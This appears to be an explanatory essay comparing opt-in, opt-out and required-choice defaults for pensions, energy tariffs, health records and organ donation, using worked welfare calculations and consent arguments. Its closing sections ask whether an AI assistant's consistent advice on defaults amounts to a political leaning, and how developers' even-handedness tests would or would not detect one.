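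Switching households to a green electricity contract doesn't necessarily lower emissions. If the supplier buys certificates from existing hydroelectric dams, thousands of households can switch without anyone generating more renewable power, and the default changes only who nominally receives the clean electricity. An assistant that advises a regulator to adopt a green default should ask how the supplier will meet the extra demand for green power.

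Time-varying prices allow a better test, because meters record what people do after they enrol. These tariffs charge more when demand is high, to encourage households to run appliances at other times. In *Default Effects and Follow-On Behaviour*, Fowlie, Wolfram and colleagues (2021) tested whether people who stay on such a tariff only through inertia ignore it, using a randomised trial with a utility in Sacramento, California. About a fifth of households joined when they had to opt in, while more than nine in ten stayed when the utility enrolled them.

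Because the trial assigned households at random, the researchers could work out how those who enrolled only by default behaved:

Saving per household enrolled only by default = (average saving in the opt-out group − average saving in the opt-in group) ÷ (share enrolled under opt-out − share enrolled under opt-in)

Both averages include households that did not enrol. For example, suppose that 20 of every 100 households join under opt-in and each saves 2 units of electricity at peak times, for a total of 40. If 95 stay under opt-out and the total is 100, the additional 75 households have saved 60 units, or 0.8 each. In the actual trial, households that enrolled only by default also responded, though less than volunteers did, and the opt-out group as a whole saved more.

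This is more encouraging than the pension results, because inertia didn't prevent people from responding to the new prices. But some households can't easily shift their electricity use, and they may pay more under a tariff they never chose. A regulator could reduce that risk by guaranteeing that nobody's bill will rise in the first year.

Pooled evidence on climate behaviour doesn't settle much about defaults. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 estimates from 91 field studies and found an average effect of zero after adjusting for publication bias. Most of these interventions gave people information, compared them with their neighbours or asked them to make a commitment. Only 11 estimates concerned nudges, with an adjusted effect of 0.17 standard deviations in the desired direction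 and an interval that included zero. The overall result also depended on including models that link effect size to precision. Without them, the data no longer favoured a zero average.

### Health records and who is missing from them

With health records, the default affects which patients researchers can study as well as how many. *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures for the Reuse of Routinely Recorded Health Data*, a review by De Man and colleagues (2023), found that on average 84% of patients agreed in studies that used opt-in and 97% in studies that used opt-out. In the only study that compared the two rules directly, the rates were 21% for opt-in and 96% for opt-out. The high opt-in average may come from projects that put unusual effort into asking, for instance by speaking to patients during a visit. A national opt-in database that relied on a letter or a website would probably get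 a lower rate.

People who agreed under opt-in were more likely to be male, well educated and well off. How far this distorts the data depends on the participation rate and on how different the missing people are:

Error in an average = share missing × (average among participants − average among those missing)

Suppose a disease affects 8% of participants and 12% of everyone else. With 21% participation, the database would show 8% when the true figure was about 11.2%. With 96% participation and the same difference between the groups, the true figure would be about 8.2%, so the database would be off by only about 0.2 percentage points. Opt-out doesn't guarantee a small error, because the few people who leave may differ greatly from those who stay. If patients with stigmatised conditions are the most likely to object, even a database with 96% participation could badly underestimate those conditions.

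Better coverage also doesn't show that patients benefit. That depends on what researchers do with the records, which studies of consent rates don't measure. A high participation rate doesn't show that people approve either, because under opt-out the participants include patients who never saw the letter.

### Whether people feel steered

Experiments have produced mixed results on whether opt-out defaults reduce people's sense of autonomy, a risk an assistant might warn a client about. In three experiments with a total of 2,083 people, Michaelsen and colleagues found that an opt-out default led more participants to make choices that benefit others, without lowering the autonomy they reported. But Arvanitis and colleagues found that defaults did reduce people's sense of autonomy.

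The results from Michaelsen and colleagues are good evidence against the claim that opt-out always makes people feel controlled. They are weaker evidence that it leaves autonomy intact, because people who don't notice a default can't feel steered by it. Feelings during an experiment may also differ from those of a worker who discovers, years later, that money has been coming out of each pay packet. An assistant can reasonably say that a loss of felt autonomy is possible but far from certain. Surveys of how people feel can't show whether a default violates someone's rights.

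### Results by field

| Field | Effect on enrolment | Effect on the final outcome | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions, United States | From 49% to 86% at one company | Extra saving of about 0.6% of pay at four companies | Some people save less than they would have chosen |
| Pensions, Britain | 14% opted out at small firms | £33–39 more in pension savings for each month enrolled | £7 more unsecured debt a month, more mortgages, fewer loan defaults |
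| Green electricity | From about 7% to 69% of contracts in a German trial | Depends on whether suppliers add renewable generation | Some households may pay more without noticing |
| Time-varying electricity prices | From about a fifth to over nine tenths in Sacramento | Larger total cut in peak use, smaller cut per enrolled household | Possible higher bills for those who can't shift their use |
| Health records | From 21% to 96% in the one direct comparison | More representative data, but no measured benefit to patients | Some people may contribute unknowingly |
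| Organ donation | Very large rise in people the law counts as donors | Small and uncertain rise in deceased donors | Disputed fall in living donors |

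## How to tell which default is better

Figures on enrolment and outcomes can show whether opt-in or opt-out is better only after someone decides what counts as a better result. People who argue about defaults use at least four standards, which often conflict.

### Four standards and a case that divides them

By one standard, the best default is what most people would choose if they understood the decision. Sunstein describes the aim as making people "better off, as judged by themselves". Since officials can't ask everyone, Sunstein and Thaler suggested the shortcut of picking the default that the fewest people opt out of.

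Total welfare is a broader standard. It adds up everyone's gains and losses, including those of people outside the scheme, so a default that most participants dislike could still be the best one.

One view is that nobody should be enrolled without their explicit consent, however much good their participation would do. This permits opt-in and required choice but rules out opt-out.

A fourth standard is how well a default protects the people least able to leave it, such as those who can't read the notice or move too often to receive it. Brazil's opt-out law failed many poor people in this way. But the standard doesn't always favour opt-in. In a pension plan, the staff who never fill in the form may be the ones who most need the savings.

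Suppose a health ministry wants to pool patients' records for research that would help everyone. Most patients would join if they understood the scheme, but a few have illnesses they need to hide from employers, and many of those few won't understand the letter explaining how to leave. If the ministry follows what most patients would choose when informed, it should use opt-out. If it requires explicit consent, it must use opt-in or make every patient choose. If it gives priority to the patients who can't follow the letter, it should use opt-in. Any of the three rules could produce the most total welfare, depending on how large the benefits and harms are.

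People's own judgement is also hard to use as a standard. Lassen and Mahler (2022), in *Free to choose or free to lose?*, found that the people targeted by paternalistic policies oppose them more than others do, both in Denmark and across nine Western democracies. Some people also like an arrangement but dislike having it imposed. Arad and Rubinstein (2018), in *The People's Perspective on Libertarian-Paternalistic Policies*, asked 1,117 students in Germany, Israel and the United States to imagine a plan that saved 8% of their pay by default. More said they would join when the government had no part in it than said they would stay in when the government enrolled them. The choice was hypothetical, but it suggests that which default the fewest people opt out of may depend on who sets it.

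### Adding up the losses

To compare defaults by total welfare, an adviser needs four quantities:

- The loss from a wrong default (*m*) is what a person loses by ending up in when they would rather be out, or the reverse.
- The cost of switching (*k*) is the time, money and effort that leaving the default takes.
- The cost of a required choice (*c*) is what answering costs each person, including people whom the default would have suited anyway.
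- The benefit to others (*e*) is what each participant adds for everyone else.

Suppose the ministry's scheme covers 1,000 patients, of whom 700 prefer to be in and 300 prefer to be out. A mismatch costs a patient 40, and nobody ever switches. A required choice costs each patient 10, after which everyone gets what they prefer. If each participant also provides a benefit of 20 to others, the results are:

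| Rule | Loss to patients | Benefit to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | 700 × 40 = 28,000 | 0 | −28,000 |
| Opt-out | 300 × 40 = 12,000 | 1,000 × 20 = 20,000 | +8,000 |
| Required choice | 1,000 × 10 = 10,000 | 700 × 20 = 14,000 | +4,000 |

If the scheme benefits nobody else, only the losses count and required choice wins, by 2,000 over opt-out. With the benefit to others, opt-out wins by 4,000. If *p* is the share of people who prefer to be in, opt-out beats required choice when

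*c* > (1 − *p*)(*m* − *e*)

The left side is the burden of asking one person. The right side is the average net harm of not asking, since each unwilling participant loses *m* but gives others *e*. Here the burden of asking is 10, which is greater than the harm of not asking, 0.3 × 20 = 6. The two rules are equally good when the benefit to others is about 6.7 per participant, so an adviser who is unsure whether that benefit is 3 or 15 can't yet tell which rule is better.

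Opt-out's lead also depends on the 300 patients who don't want to take part. Of the 20,000 in benefits, 6,000 comes from them, and without that 6,000, required choice would win.

The assumption that nobody switches also matters. If half of the mismatched patients switched, losing 5 each by doing so, the total loss under opt-out would fall to 150 × 40 + 150 × 5 = 6,750. Opt-out would then beat required choice even with no benefit to others.

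An average loss can obscure much larger losses to a few patients. Suppose again that nobody switches, but that 50 of the 300 have an illness they want to keep private and would lose 400 each rather than 40. The loss under opt-out rises to 30,000 and the total for opt-out falls to −10,000, while the total for required choice stays at +4,000. The larger loss for 5% of patients is enough to make required choice the better default.

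The figure of 20 has to be based on final outcomes, not enrolment. For example, adding one person who has not stated a choice to a donor register brings far less benefit on average than one transplant.

### When a required choice is worth its cost

The example leaves out time. Someone who puts off switching may be waiting sensibly for a quiet week, or may go on waiting for years. Carroll, Choi and colleagues (2009), in *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, built a model of pension saving around this difference. A worker whose ideal saving rate is *s* starts at a default rate *d*, and each period spent there costs

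*L* = κ(*s* − *d*)²

where κ sets how quickly the loss grows with distance from the ideal. The cost of switching varies at random from one period to the next, and the worker switches once it falls below some cutoff. Waiting for a cheap moment is therefore worth something. But workers who give too much weight to the present set the cutoff too low and wait too long.

Requiring people to choose ends the procrastination but also stops them from waiting for a convenient moment. Carroll and colleagues found that a required choice is best when people procrastinate badly, even if their ideal rates differ only a little. When people procrastinate little, the best default is in the middle of their ideal rates if they want similar things, but may be near one end of the range if they want very different things. A default near one end suits some people and is so wrong for others that they leave it at once.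 For someone who procrastinates, a slightly wrong default can do more harm than a terrible one, because changing it never seems urgent. This is a reason to doubt the rule of choosing the default that the fewest people leave.

The paper also describes a natural experiment at a large American financial company. Until November 1997, new employees had 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the pension plan, and only about 5% did not. The company then replaced the form with a telephone line for people who wanted to enrol. Three months after being hired, employees who had received the form were 28 percentage points more likely to be in the plan than those hired after the change. The later recruits took up to 30 months to reach similar saving rates.

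The company treated a missing form as a "no", so it had an unadvertised opt-in default rather than a strict required choice. It moved from paper to telephone at the same time, so Carroll and colleagues could not separate the two effects. Still, the result is good evidence that many employees who don't enrol under opt-in haven't decided against saving. The same reasoning may not apply to organ donation, where requiring an answer hardly changed real registrations.

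How well a required choice works depends on how well people choose. Carroll and colleagues think that workers know roughly how much they want to save but are often poor at choosing investments. An employer could therefore require workers to choose a saving rate while providing a default fund for the money.

### Whether the cost of switching is real

Workers often behave as if changing a pension default were very burdensome. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Optimal Defaults with Normative Ambiguity*, call this apparent burden the "as-if" cost, γ. A worker leaves the default only if the gain is larger than γ, but the switch itself lowers the worker's welfare by only πγ, where π is between 0 and 1.

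The value of π depends on why people stay. If the paperwork really is that burdensome, π is 1. If they never think about the pension at all, π is 0, because filling in the form would have taken them almost no effort. If they are reluctant to give up something they already have, π could be anywhere between 0 and 1, since economists disagree about whether that reluctance should count as part of a person's welfare. Economists can estimate γ from data on people's choices, but they can't estimate π that way.

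This uncertainty can reverse the advice. Goldin and Reck prove that, unless everyone wants the same thing, making people choose is the best policy when π is low enough and the worst when π is high enough. In one company's pension data, the turning point was 8% of the as-if cost, or about $160 for the median employee, who behaved as if switching cost about $2,000. The company should have made employees choose if π was below that point, but above it the best policy was to set the default at the saving rate that the fewest employees would leave, which also earned the largest employer contribution.

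The invented health scheme has a similar turning point. When the benefit to others is 20, required choice is better than opt-out if the burden of answering is less than 6 for each patient. The ministry could observe that patients avoid the question without knowing whether that burden is 10 or 1.

Bernheim, Fradkin and Popov (2015) estimated the best pension default under several explanations of why people stick with defaults and found, more reassuringly, that it changed little. The default that the fewest people leave was either the best or nearly as good. Goldin and Reck explain that the best default tends to be stable in this way when requiring everyone to choose is not an option, so the two results are compatible. An adviser who compares only opt-in with opt-out can therefore worry less about π than one who also considers requiring a choice.

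*Optimal Default Options* (Bernheim and Mueller Gastell, 2020) improves on counting the people who leave. It shows that when there are only a few options and switching takes little effort, the designer should give more weight to people who find switching harder. Suppose that switching takes 1 unit of effort for each of the 700 patients who want to be in and 3 units for each of the 300 who want to be out, and that everyone in the wrong place switches. Patients then spend 700 units under opt-in and 900 under opt-out, so opt-in is better for them overall, although most want to be in. Measuring welfare properly is therefore some of the reason to protect the people least able to leave, and that protection needn't be a separate moral principle.

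They also examine defaults that can take many values, such as a saving rate, when higher values benefit other people. If people's ideal rates follow a bell curve and they don't exaggerate the cost of switching too much, the best default lies between the 50th and 84th percentiles of those rates, and rises with the benefit to others. Even a very large benefit doesn't justify the highest possible default, because more people would opt out of it.

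Most of these models treat the cost of switching as the effort of carrying out a decision already made. For organ donation, the hard part may be making the decision. *Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2020) proposes a theory of defaults based on information costs, which may suit such cases better.

### What people's choices reveal

In the invented example, we know that 700 people want to be in. A real ministry would have to find this out, and it couldn't get the number from a register, because under opt-out a register includes both people who want to be in and people who are in only because they did nothing.

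Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much the ministry could learn by trying both rules on comparable groups. In their example, 40% of an internet company's customers share their data under opt-in and 65% share it under opt-out. The 40% acted to join, so they presumably want to share. The 35% who left under opt-out presumably don't. The other 25% follow whichever default they meet. Among the customers whose choice doesn't depend on the default, the share who want to share is

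40 ÷ (40 + 35) ≈ 53%

The calculation assumes that no one rejects an option because it is the default, and the students' reaction to government enrolment gives some reason to doubt that. It also doesn't show what the 25% want, so anywhere from 40% to 65% of all customers could want to share.

The gap is much wider for health records. In the one direct comparison, 21% of patients took part under opt-in and 96% under opt-out. If the two groups were comparable, only a quarter of patients would choose the same way under either rule, and 84% of that quarter wanted to be in. The rest would follow whichever default they were given, so the share of all patients who want to be in could be anywhere from 21% to 96%. The ministry cannot safely assume that these passive patients want what the active ones want. Goldin and Reck found in pension records that employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly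 related to whether they preferred to enrol.

The German trial of green electricity had the opposite result. About 7% of contracts were green under opt-in and 69% under opt-out, so among households that would make the same choice under either default, only about 18% wanted the green tariff. The rule of fewest departures favours the ordinary tariff, because 7% of households left it while 31% left the green one. A regulator could still prefer the green default if it really lowers emissions.

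### Whether silence can be consent

The welfare calculation subtracts the losses of the 300 unwilling patients from other people's gains. Many people think this is wrong for decisions about bodies or private records, because using either requires permission and silence isn't permission.

*Opt-out organ donation without presumptions* (Saunders, 2012) accepts that donation needs consent but argues that silence can provide it. When a committee chair asks for objections and nobody speaks, the members have agreed, and the chair isn't guessing what they think. Saunders argues that people who don't register an objection to donation have likewise actually consented, given certain background conditions. This would answer Thaler's complaint that nobody should presume consent. But a committee's silence counts as consent only if the members heard the question and could easily have objected, so a donor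 law would need to meet similar conditions.

*Bioethics in Faith and Practice, Volume 3, Number 1* (2017) reports the philosopher T. M. Wilkinson's reply that someone may fail to opt out through indecision or apathy. The health records figures support this. Of every 96 patients who took part under opt-out, about 75 would have stayed out under opt-in, again assuming comparable groups, so we can infer almost nothing about what they wanted from their failure to opt out. In a field experiment on cookie banners, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin's *Designing Consent* similarly found that users dismissed many banners without making a choice.

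Saunders can reasonably answer that consent doesn't have to reveal a wish. Someone who signs a contract without much thought is still bound by it. If people know the rule and can object in a minute, their silence might bind them in the same way, whatever their reasons. The dispute then depends partly on whether people know the rule, which a ministry can check by asking a random sample of unregistered people what will happen to their organs under the law.

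Some critics of opt-out want people to give informed consent, not just to know the rule. *Opt-out, mandated choice and informed consent* (Saunders, 2023), which replies to these critics, notes that several of them prefer required choice. But many people who join an opt-in register tick a box while renewing a driving licence and learn little about donation first. Critics who reject opt-out because people are poorly informed should have doubts about those registrations too. Their case is stronger if they argue that even an uninformed yes gives permission, whereas silence does not.

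Another defence of opt-out doesn't require actual consent. Saunders claimed that "normative consent", an idea from the philosopher David Estlund, is enough. On this view, if refusing would be wrong, the absence of consent may not matter. Potts, Verheijde and colleagues criticise this claim. The argument seems to apply equally to people who registered an objection, so its defenders need some other reason to respect a refusal. The National Academies' *Organ Donation* (2006) distinguishes presumed consent from routine removal. A government that relies on patients' need for organs rather than on donors' agreement should say so.

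The ministry could try to include the objection in its calculation. If using records without asking wrongs all 1,000 patients, required choice scores higher than opt-out when the wrong to each patient is equivalent to a loss of more than 4. If it wrongs only the 300 unwilling patients, the threshold is about 13. Someone who regards consent as a right will reject this calculation, since no benefit to others would change their answer.

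Taking an organ after death can save a life and can't cause the donor pain. A leaked medical record can harm someone who is still alive, though patients who learn that their records are being shared can stop further sharing. A person could therefore accept silence as consent in one case and not in the other.

Required choice is the obvious compromise, because it requires an explicit answer and, in the invented example, does much better than opt-in. But it works only if people answer, and many in Virginia refused to when the state asked them about organ donation. The American company got nearly everyone to reply by putting its form in a packet with other forms that were required by law. Even then, required choice needs a default for the few who don't answer.

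### What an adviser has to know

No single default suits every field. An opt-out pension is easy to defend where most staff want to save and can leave without trouble, while a required choice is better where their needs differ widely and they procrastinate. A default fund makes sense for people who know little about investing. Organ donation and health records depend on a view about consent that the welfare figures can't supply. Before recommending a rule, an adviser needs to know:

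- how many people would want to be in if they understood the decision, which Bernheim and Mueller Gastell suggest finding out by making a trial group choose
- what a mismatch costs in each direction, who would lose most, and whether they could undo it later
- how many people in the wrong place would switch, and whether the rest stay because switching is costly or because they never think about it
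- which groups would find it hardest to learn of the default or leave it
- what answering a compulsory question would cost people, and what would happen to those who didn't answer
- how much each extra participant would really help others, and whether a tax, better staffing or some other measure would achieve more
- whether the people affected, and the law, accept silence as permission in that field

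## Whether a leaning on defaults is a political stance

Suppose an audit found that an assistant recommended opt-in for organ donation to every official who asked. A critic could argue that this advice was political:

1. Choosing between opt-in and opt-out means ranking individual consent against collective benefit.
2. Citizens and parties reasonably disagree about that ranking.
3. The assistant gives one ranking whoever asks and whatever the evidence.
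4. So the assistant takes a political stance.

A stance here means a pattern of advice that favours one side of a political dispute. A critic doesn't have to show that the assistant has opinions or that its developer intended the pattern. The same argument would apply to an assistant that always recommended opt-out.

### Facts and values in the choice of a default

Officials can care equally about consent and still recommend different donor laws, because they expect different results. Suppose three advisers each estimate how many extra deceased donors opt-out would bring Germany in a year, and decide how many would justify the change:

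| Adviser | Extra donors expected | Extra donors needed to justify opt-out | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | Opt-out |
| B | 100 | 200 | Opt-in |
| C | 250 | 200 | Opt-out |

A and B agree about the facts but give consent different weight. B and C give consent the same weight and disagree only about the facts, and the evidence is consistent with both of their estimates. Someone who saw only B's and C's advice could easily mistake their factual disagreement for a political one.

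An auditor could tell an assistant, in separate conversations, to assume that opt-out organ donation would add 50, 100 or 200 donors a year. The number at which the assistant's advice changes indicates how much weight it gives to consent. If the advice never changes, the assistant may be treating consent as a right that no number of donors can outweigh, or it may be ignoring the figures.

The critic's description of the choice doesn't fit every field. The dispute over pensions is mainly about paternalism, which is a different political question. With online tracking, an opt-out rule often benefits a company most. *Improving Privacy Protection in the area of Behavioural Targeting* (2025) notes that requiring opt-in consent could itself be a nudge, because people who do nothing then disclose less data. A government might choose opt-in for that reason, with the collective aim of reducing tracking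 across the whole population. An assistant that tells a European company not to rely on pre-ticked boxes may simply be reporting the law.

The description fits organ donation and pooled health records best. Even in those cases, we can infer a ranking from advice only if we know what results the adviser expects.

### Who objects to opt-out

People disagree about opt-out, but not mainly along party lines. In the Bundestag, both supporters and opponents of the donor bill come from several parties.

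Hagman, Erlandsson and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of paternalistic alternatives on attitudes toward default nudges*, asked two samples of Swedes about four changes from opt-in to opt-out. Unless people opted out, these would register them as organ donors, add a climate fee to their air fares, raise their pension contributions with each pay rise, and call them to a cancer screening at 40. The 608 people who completed the first survey accepted about 2.7 of the four changes on average.

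In both surveys, acceptance was lower among people with a more individualistic outlook, who tended to agree, for example, that the government interferes too much in everyday life, and higher among more egalitarian people. The statistical models explained only 12% and 17% of the differences in acceptance, so a person's outlook only weakly predicts their view of a particular default. Hagman and colleagues also cite a 2016 study by Jung and Mellers, which found that people with libertarian values were more likely to disapprove of nudges.

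Left-right position made no significant difference in the first survey, the only one for which the researchers report testing it. The analysis had already adjusted for individualism and egalitarianism, which overlap with left-right politics, so the result shows only that left-right position added little once those were known. The left and the right may still disagree about defaults.

Every change in the surveys also went from opt-in to opt-out, so some participants may have objected to change itself rather than to the opt-out rule. Mirrored questions, which would also ask about changes from opt-out to opt-in, would remove this weakness. Acceptance also depended on the alternative participants were told about. The researchers expected opt-out to look better beside a compulsory rule, but participants in the second survey who were told the alternative was compulsion accepted opt-out less. They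 averaged 3.3 on a scale from −12 to 12, compared with 4.5 among those told of no alternative.

Judgements of nudges also depend on their purpose. Tannenbaum, Fox and Rogers (2017), in *On the misplaced politics of behavioural policy interventions*, found that Americans judged the same kinds of nudge more favourably when the examples were tied to aims or politicians they supported. Someone may therefore support opt-out organ donation because they want more transplants, without having a general view about consent. An assistant might similarly recommend opt-in for AI training data because it learned from writers who dislike the data collection. An auditor could check for this by keeping the rule the same and changing its purpose, for instance by asking whether employees should give 1% of their pay to a hospital by default, and then asking the same about an employers' lobby.

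The critic is right that reasonable people disagree about how to rank consent and collective benefit, but much of the public argument about defaults is about something else.

### Whether assistants give one ranking

The claim that an assistant gives the same ranking to everyone has the least support. Nobody appears to have tested it for defaults, and related evidence suggests answers often vary. Chalkidis found that opinions shifted with the user's view, and Zhao and colleagues found that choices in medical cases varied with who was making the decision. Montero-Porras and colleagues concluded that a model's tendency to follow a pre-filled default is not a stable property of the model.

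Answers to openly political questions are somewhat more stable. Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, questioned nine models about 24 issues. They reversed the questions, added arguments and, for most issues, changed the language. The stance stayed the same in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs (55%). Grok-3-mini changed its stance on five issues and Mistral-7B on 19.

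Even 55% may be too high for contested questions, because the list included questions with easy answers, such as whether women should have the same rights as men. One question, whether children should make the main decisions about their own lives, was closer to the dispute over consent. Paraphrasing it was enough to make five of the nine models give contradictory answers at least once.

If assistants have a stable ranking, it may not favour the individual. In *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026), eight models played characters in 20 political scenarios, such as a dispute over a union, and other models scored the values they expressed from 0 to 20. Collective responsibility averaged 16.4 and egalitarianism 17.0, while deference to authority averaged 6.1. These scores count against the idea that assistants are simply individualist, though someone can believe strongly in collective responsibility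 and still think that organ donation requires explicit consent. The role-play also pushed models to take sides. Their commitment to a position, scored from 0 to 5, averaged 3.1 when the researchers asked them directly and 4.5 during the scenarios.

None of these studies varied the evidence about a policy to see whether the advice changed, so the critic's argument can't yet be used against any particular assistant. It would apply if an assistant kept the same leaning when an audit varied the user, the existing law and the facts.

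### When a leaning is unexamined

A political leaning is unexamined if neither the developer, the assistant nor the user has stated the value behind the advice. The developer could state it in published rules for the model, and the assistant could state it in an answer by explaining that it recommends opt-in because it treats consent as a right. The user could also state it, as when a minister says the government will not take organs without explicit permission and asks for a law to match.

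Stating the value behind a recommendation lets people argue with it, though it doesn't make the advice correct or neutral. Someone who disagrees can reject the value and keep the factual part of the answer. Defaults in forms and code come without stated reasons, so they are more likely than policy advice to contain an unexamined leaning.

Some of the values that developers state bear on the dispute without settling it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) lists traits the company has trained its models on, including one that describes a "core value of allowing humans free choices in high-stakes political questions". The trait is about avoiding propaganda and manipulation, and doesn't mention defaults. A model might still extend it to organ donation and conclude that people should be donors only if they opt in. This is conjecture, but if it happened, the developer would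 have stated a value without examining what it implies for donor laws.

### What developers' tests of even-handedness measure

OpenAI and Anthropic both test their models for political bias. Developers are most likely to notice a leaning on defaults through these tests, but the tests measure other things.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions that run from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model looks for five faults:

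- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's political language
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than another
- refusing to answer without good reason

OpenAI found little bias on neutral prompts and moderate bias on charged ones. Strongly liberal prompts had the largest effect. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's actual responses showed any sign of political bias.

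This test could catch an assistant that announced its support for opt-in or left out the case for opt-out. But the topics come from American party platforms and cultural disputes, where donor defaults rarely come up. The grader would also have to recognise the choice of a default as political. A patient registration form contains no opinion or dismissive language, so it would probably pass whether the donor box was ticked or unticked by default. So the 0.01% figure is not evidence that leanings on defaults are rare.

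Anthropic's test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. Each pair has one prompt from the left and one from the right, such as requests to argue for the Democrats' and the Republicans' approaches to healthcare. In November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

The score only compares how helpful two answers are. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* explains that the grader judges the first answer better, the second better, or the two similarly helpful, and only the last counts as even-handed. A model could write equally good speeches for and against the Bundestag bill, score 100%, and still tell every official who wanted advice to keep opt-in. Anthropic's set does include some questions about what the model would support. But if the model politely preferred opt-in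 in both answers, with the same amount of detail, the grader could reasonably call them similarly helpful.

Later results have the same limit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% on the same test without a system prompt (the company's standing instructions), up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The gain came from humorous stories with a political point and requests to persuade the user. These tasks matter, but they have little to do with which policy a model recommends.

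Graders also apply different standards of even-handedness. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair of answers as even-handed when one of them sounded helpful and neutral but avoided the request. Such a grader might pass a full defence of opt-in paired with a vague answer about opt-out.

The larger difficulty is that opt-in is neither a left-wing nor a right-wing policy. Pairs that would detect a leaning need one user who puts consent first and another who puts patients first, whatever their party, and each question has to appear with both existing laws. Other recent tests contain useful parts of such a design:

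- *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) compares a model's tone as well as its helpfulness across paired subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. With opt-in and opt-out as a pair, this method could catch an assistant that described one of them more warmly.
- *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) applies a different standard of neutrality to each type of request, including questions about what someone "should" do, which is what the German official asks. So far its political analysis covers only the American left and right.
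- *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) treats an answer as neutral if people on both sides approve of it. In a study with 7,434 participants, liberals approved of the default answers from every model except Grok more than conservatives did. An auditor could use this method for defaults by grouping the raters according to their views on consent.

### Clear tendencies without a favoured party

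*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a model can have definite tendencies on many issues and still favour no party. For this study of Sweden's 2026 election, the researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as opinion pieces and policy briefs, on each of 107 policy proposals. Each task came in neutral, supportive and critical versions, which made 24,717 prompts per model and about 148,000 texts in all. Another model then classified each text as entirely for the proposal, mostly for it, neutral, mostly against it, entirely against it, or a refusal.

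The researchers counted a clear tendency when at least half of a model's texts on a proposal, in the neutral version, fell into the same category:

| Model | Proposals with a clear tendency | Towards support | Towards neutral text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 84 (79%) | 7 | 77 |
| Gemini | 70 (65%) | 27 | 43 |
| Grok | 59 (55%) | 50 | 9 |
| Mistral | 53 (50%) | 31 | 22 |
| Claude | 52 (49%) | 21 | 31 |
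| DeepSeek | 49 (46%) | 38 | 11 |

Three of the six models had a clear tendency on most proposals, and the other three had one on just under half. GPT's tendency was nearly always to write balanced text, which isn't a leaning in the ordinary sense. No model had a clear tendency against any proposal.

The researchers placed each model and each party on a scale from −2 (completely against) to +2 (completely for) for 97 proposals, then averaged the gaps between them. The Social Democrats came closest to all six models, with average gaps of 1.45 to 1.52, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant for any model.

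An invented example shows how both results can hold. Suppose there are ten proposals. Party A strongly supports five of them and strongly opposes the other five, while Party B takes the opposite side each time. A model that strongly supports all ten has the same average gap to each party:

(5 × 0 + 5 × 4) / 10 = 2

A model that is neutral on all ten also has a gap of 2 to each party, so the comparison with parties can't distinguish a model that supports everything from one that supports nothing.

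The real results contain a similar case. Apart from Grok, the models averaged +0.83 on introducing a third legal gender and +0.79 on repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act. The Christian Democrats and the Sweden Democrats strongly support the repeal and strongly oppose a third gender, so most of the models' answers matched these parties' position on the repeal but not on the third gender.

The prompts probably caused part of this agreement. For example, the neutral prompt on euro adoption asked for an essay on "why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which is close to asking for support. Bruinsma and colleagues warn against reading these tendencies as political support. If they had also included each proposal's opposite, they could have distinguished a preference from a habit of agreeing with the question.

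The closeness to the Social Democrats may also mean little. If a model is neutral on everything, its distance from a party depends only on how strong that party's positions are, so it will always be closest to the party with the mildest positions. The headline of Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) may have a similar problem, since a model can end up in the middle either by writing balanced texts or by supporting proposals from both sides.

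Grok was the exception on several issues. It opposed a third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly supported the repeal (+1.92), a consistently conservative pattern. Yet its average gaps to the Social Democrats and to the Moderates, the main party of the right, were practically the same, so the pattern was visible only in the results for individual issues.

If Party A wanted opt-in for five policies and opt-out for another five, and Party B wanted the reverse, an assistant that always recommended opt-in would agree with each party on five of the ten. A finding that an assistant favours no party therefore doesn't rule out that it always recommends opt-in. None of the 107 Swedish proposals in the study was about a default rule, so we can't tell from it whether such a leaning exists.

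Some test formats may produce a political leaning that ordinary use would not. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) reports that one model continued all 84 of the paper's open-ended political prompts with balanced text. It suggests that the left-wing lean in other studies may come from making models choose between fixed answers. But officials sometimes ask for a single recommendation, so an answer that appears only when a model has to choose still matters to them.

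### Whether any answer can be neutral

Some people would say that looking for a leaning is pointless because no default is neutral. A person who does nothing must end up as either a donor or a non-donor, and a required choice burdens people who would rather not decide. Any recommendation is then political, including one to keep the current law. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that no one can avoid taking some position on a political topic, even by doing nothing. If an assistant refuses to discuss the Bundestag bill, its silence may slightly help the side that wants no change.

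The philosopher John Rawls distinguished three kinds of neutrality, which *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) applies to AI. Neutrality of procedure means reaching a decision by a method that doesn't assume one side's values. Neutrality of aim means not trying to help either side. Neutrality of effect means not actually helping either side, which Rawls thought impossible. An assistant can't achieve neutrality of effect on donor laws, since even an accurate summary of the evidence will help one side. But it can apply the same rules to both sides, and its developer can avoid trying to favour one.

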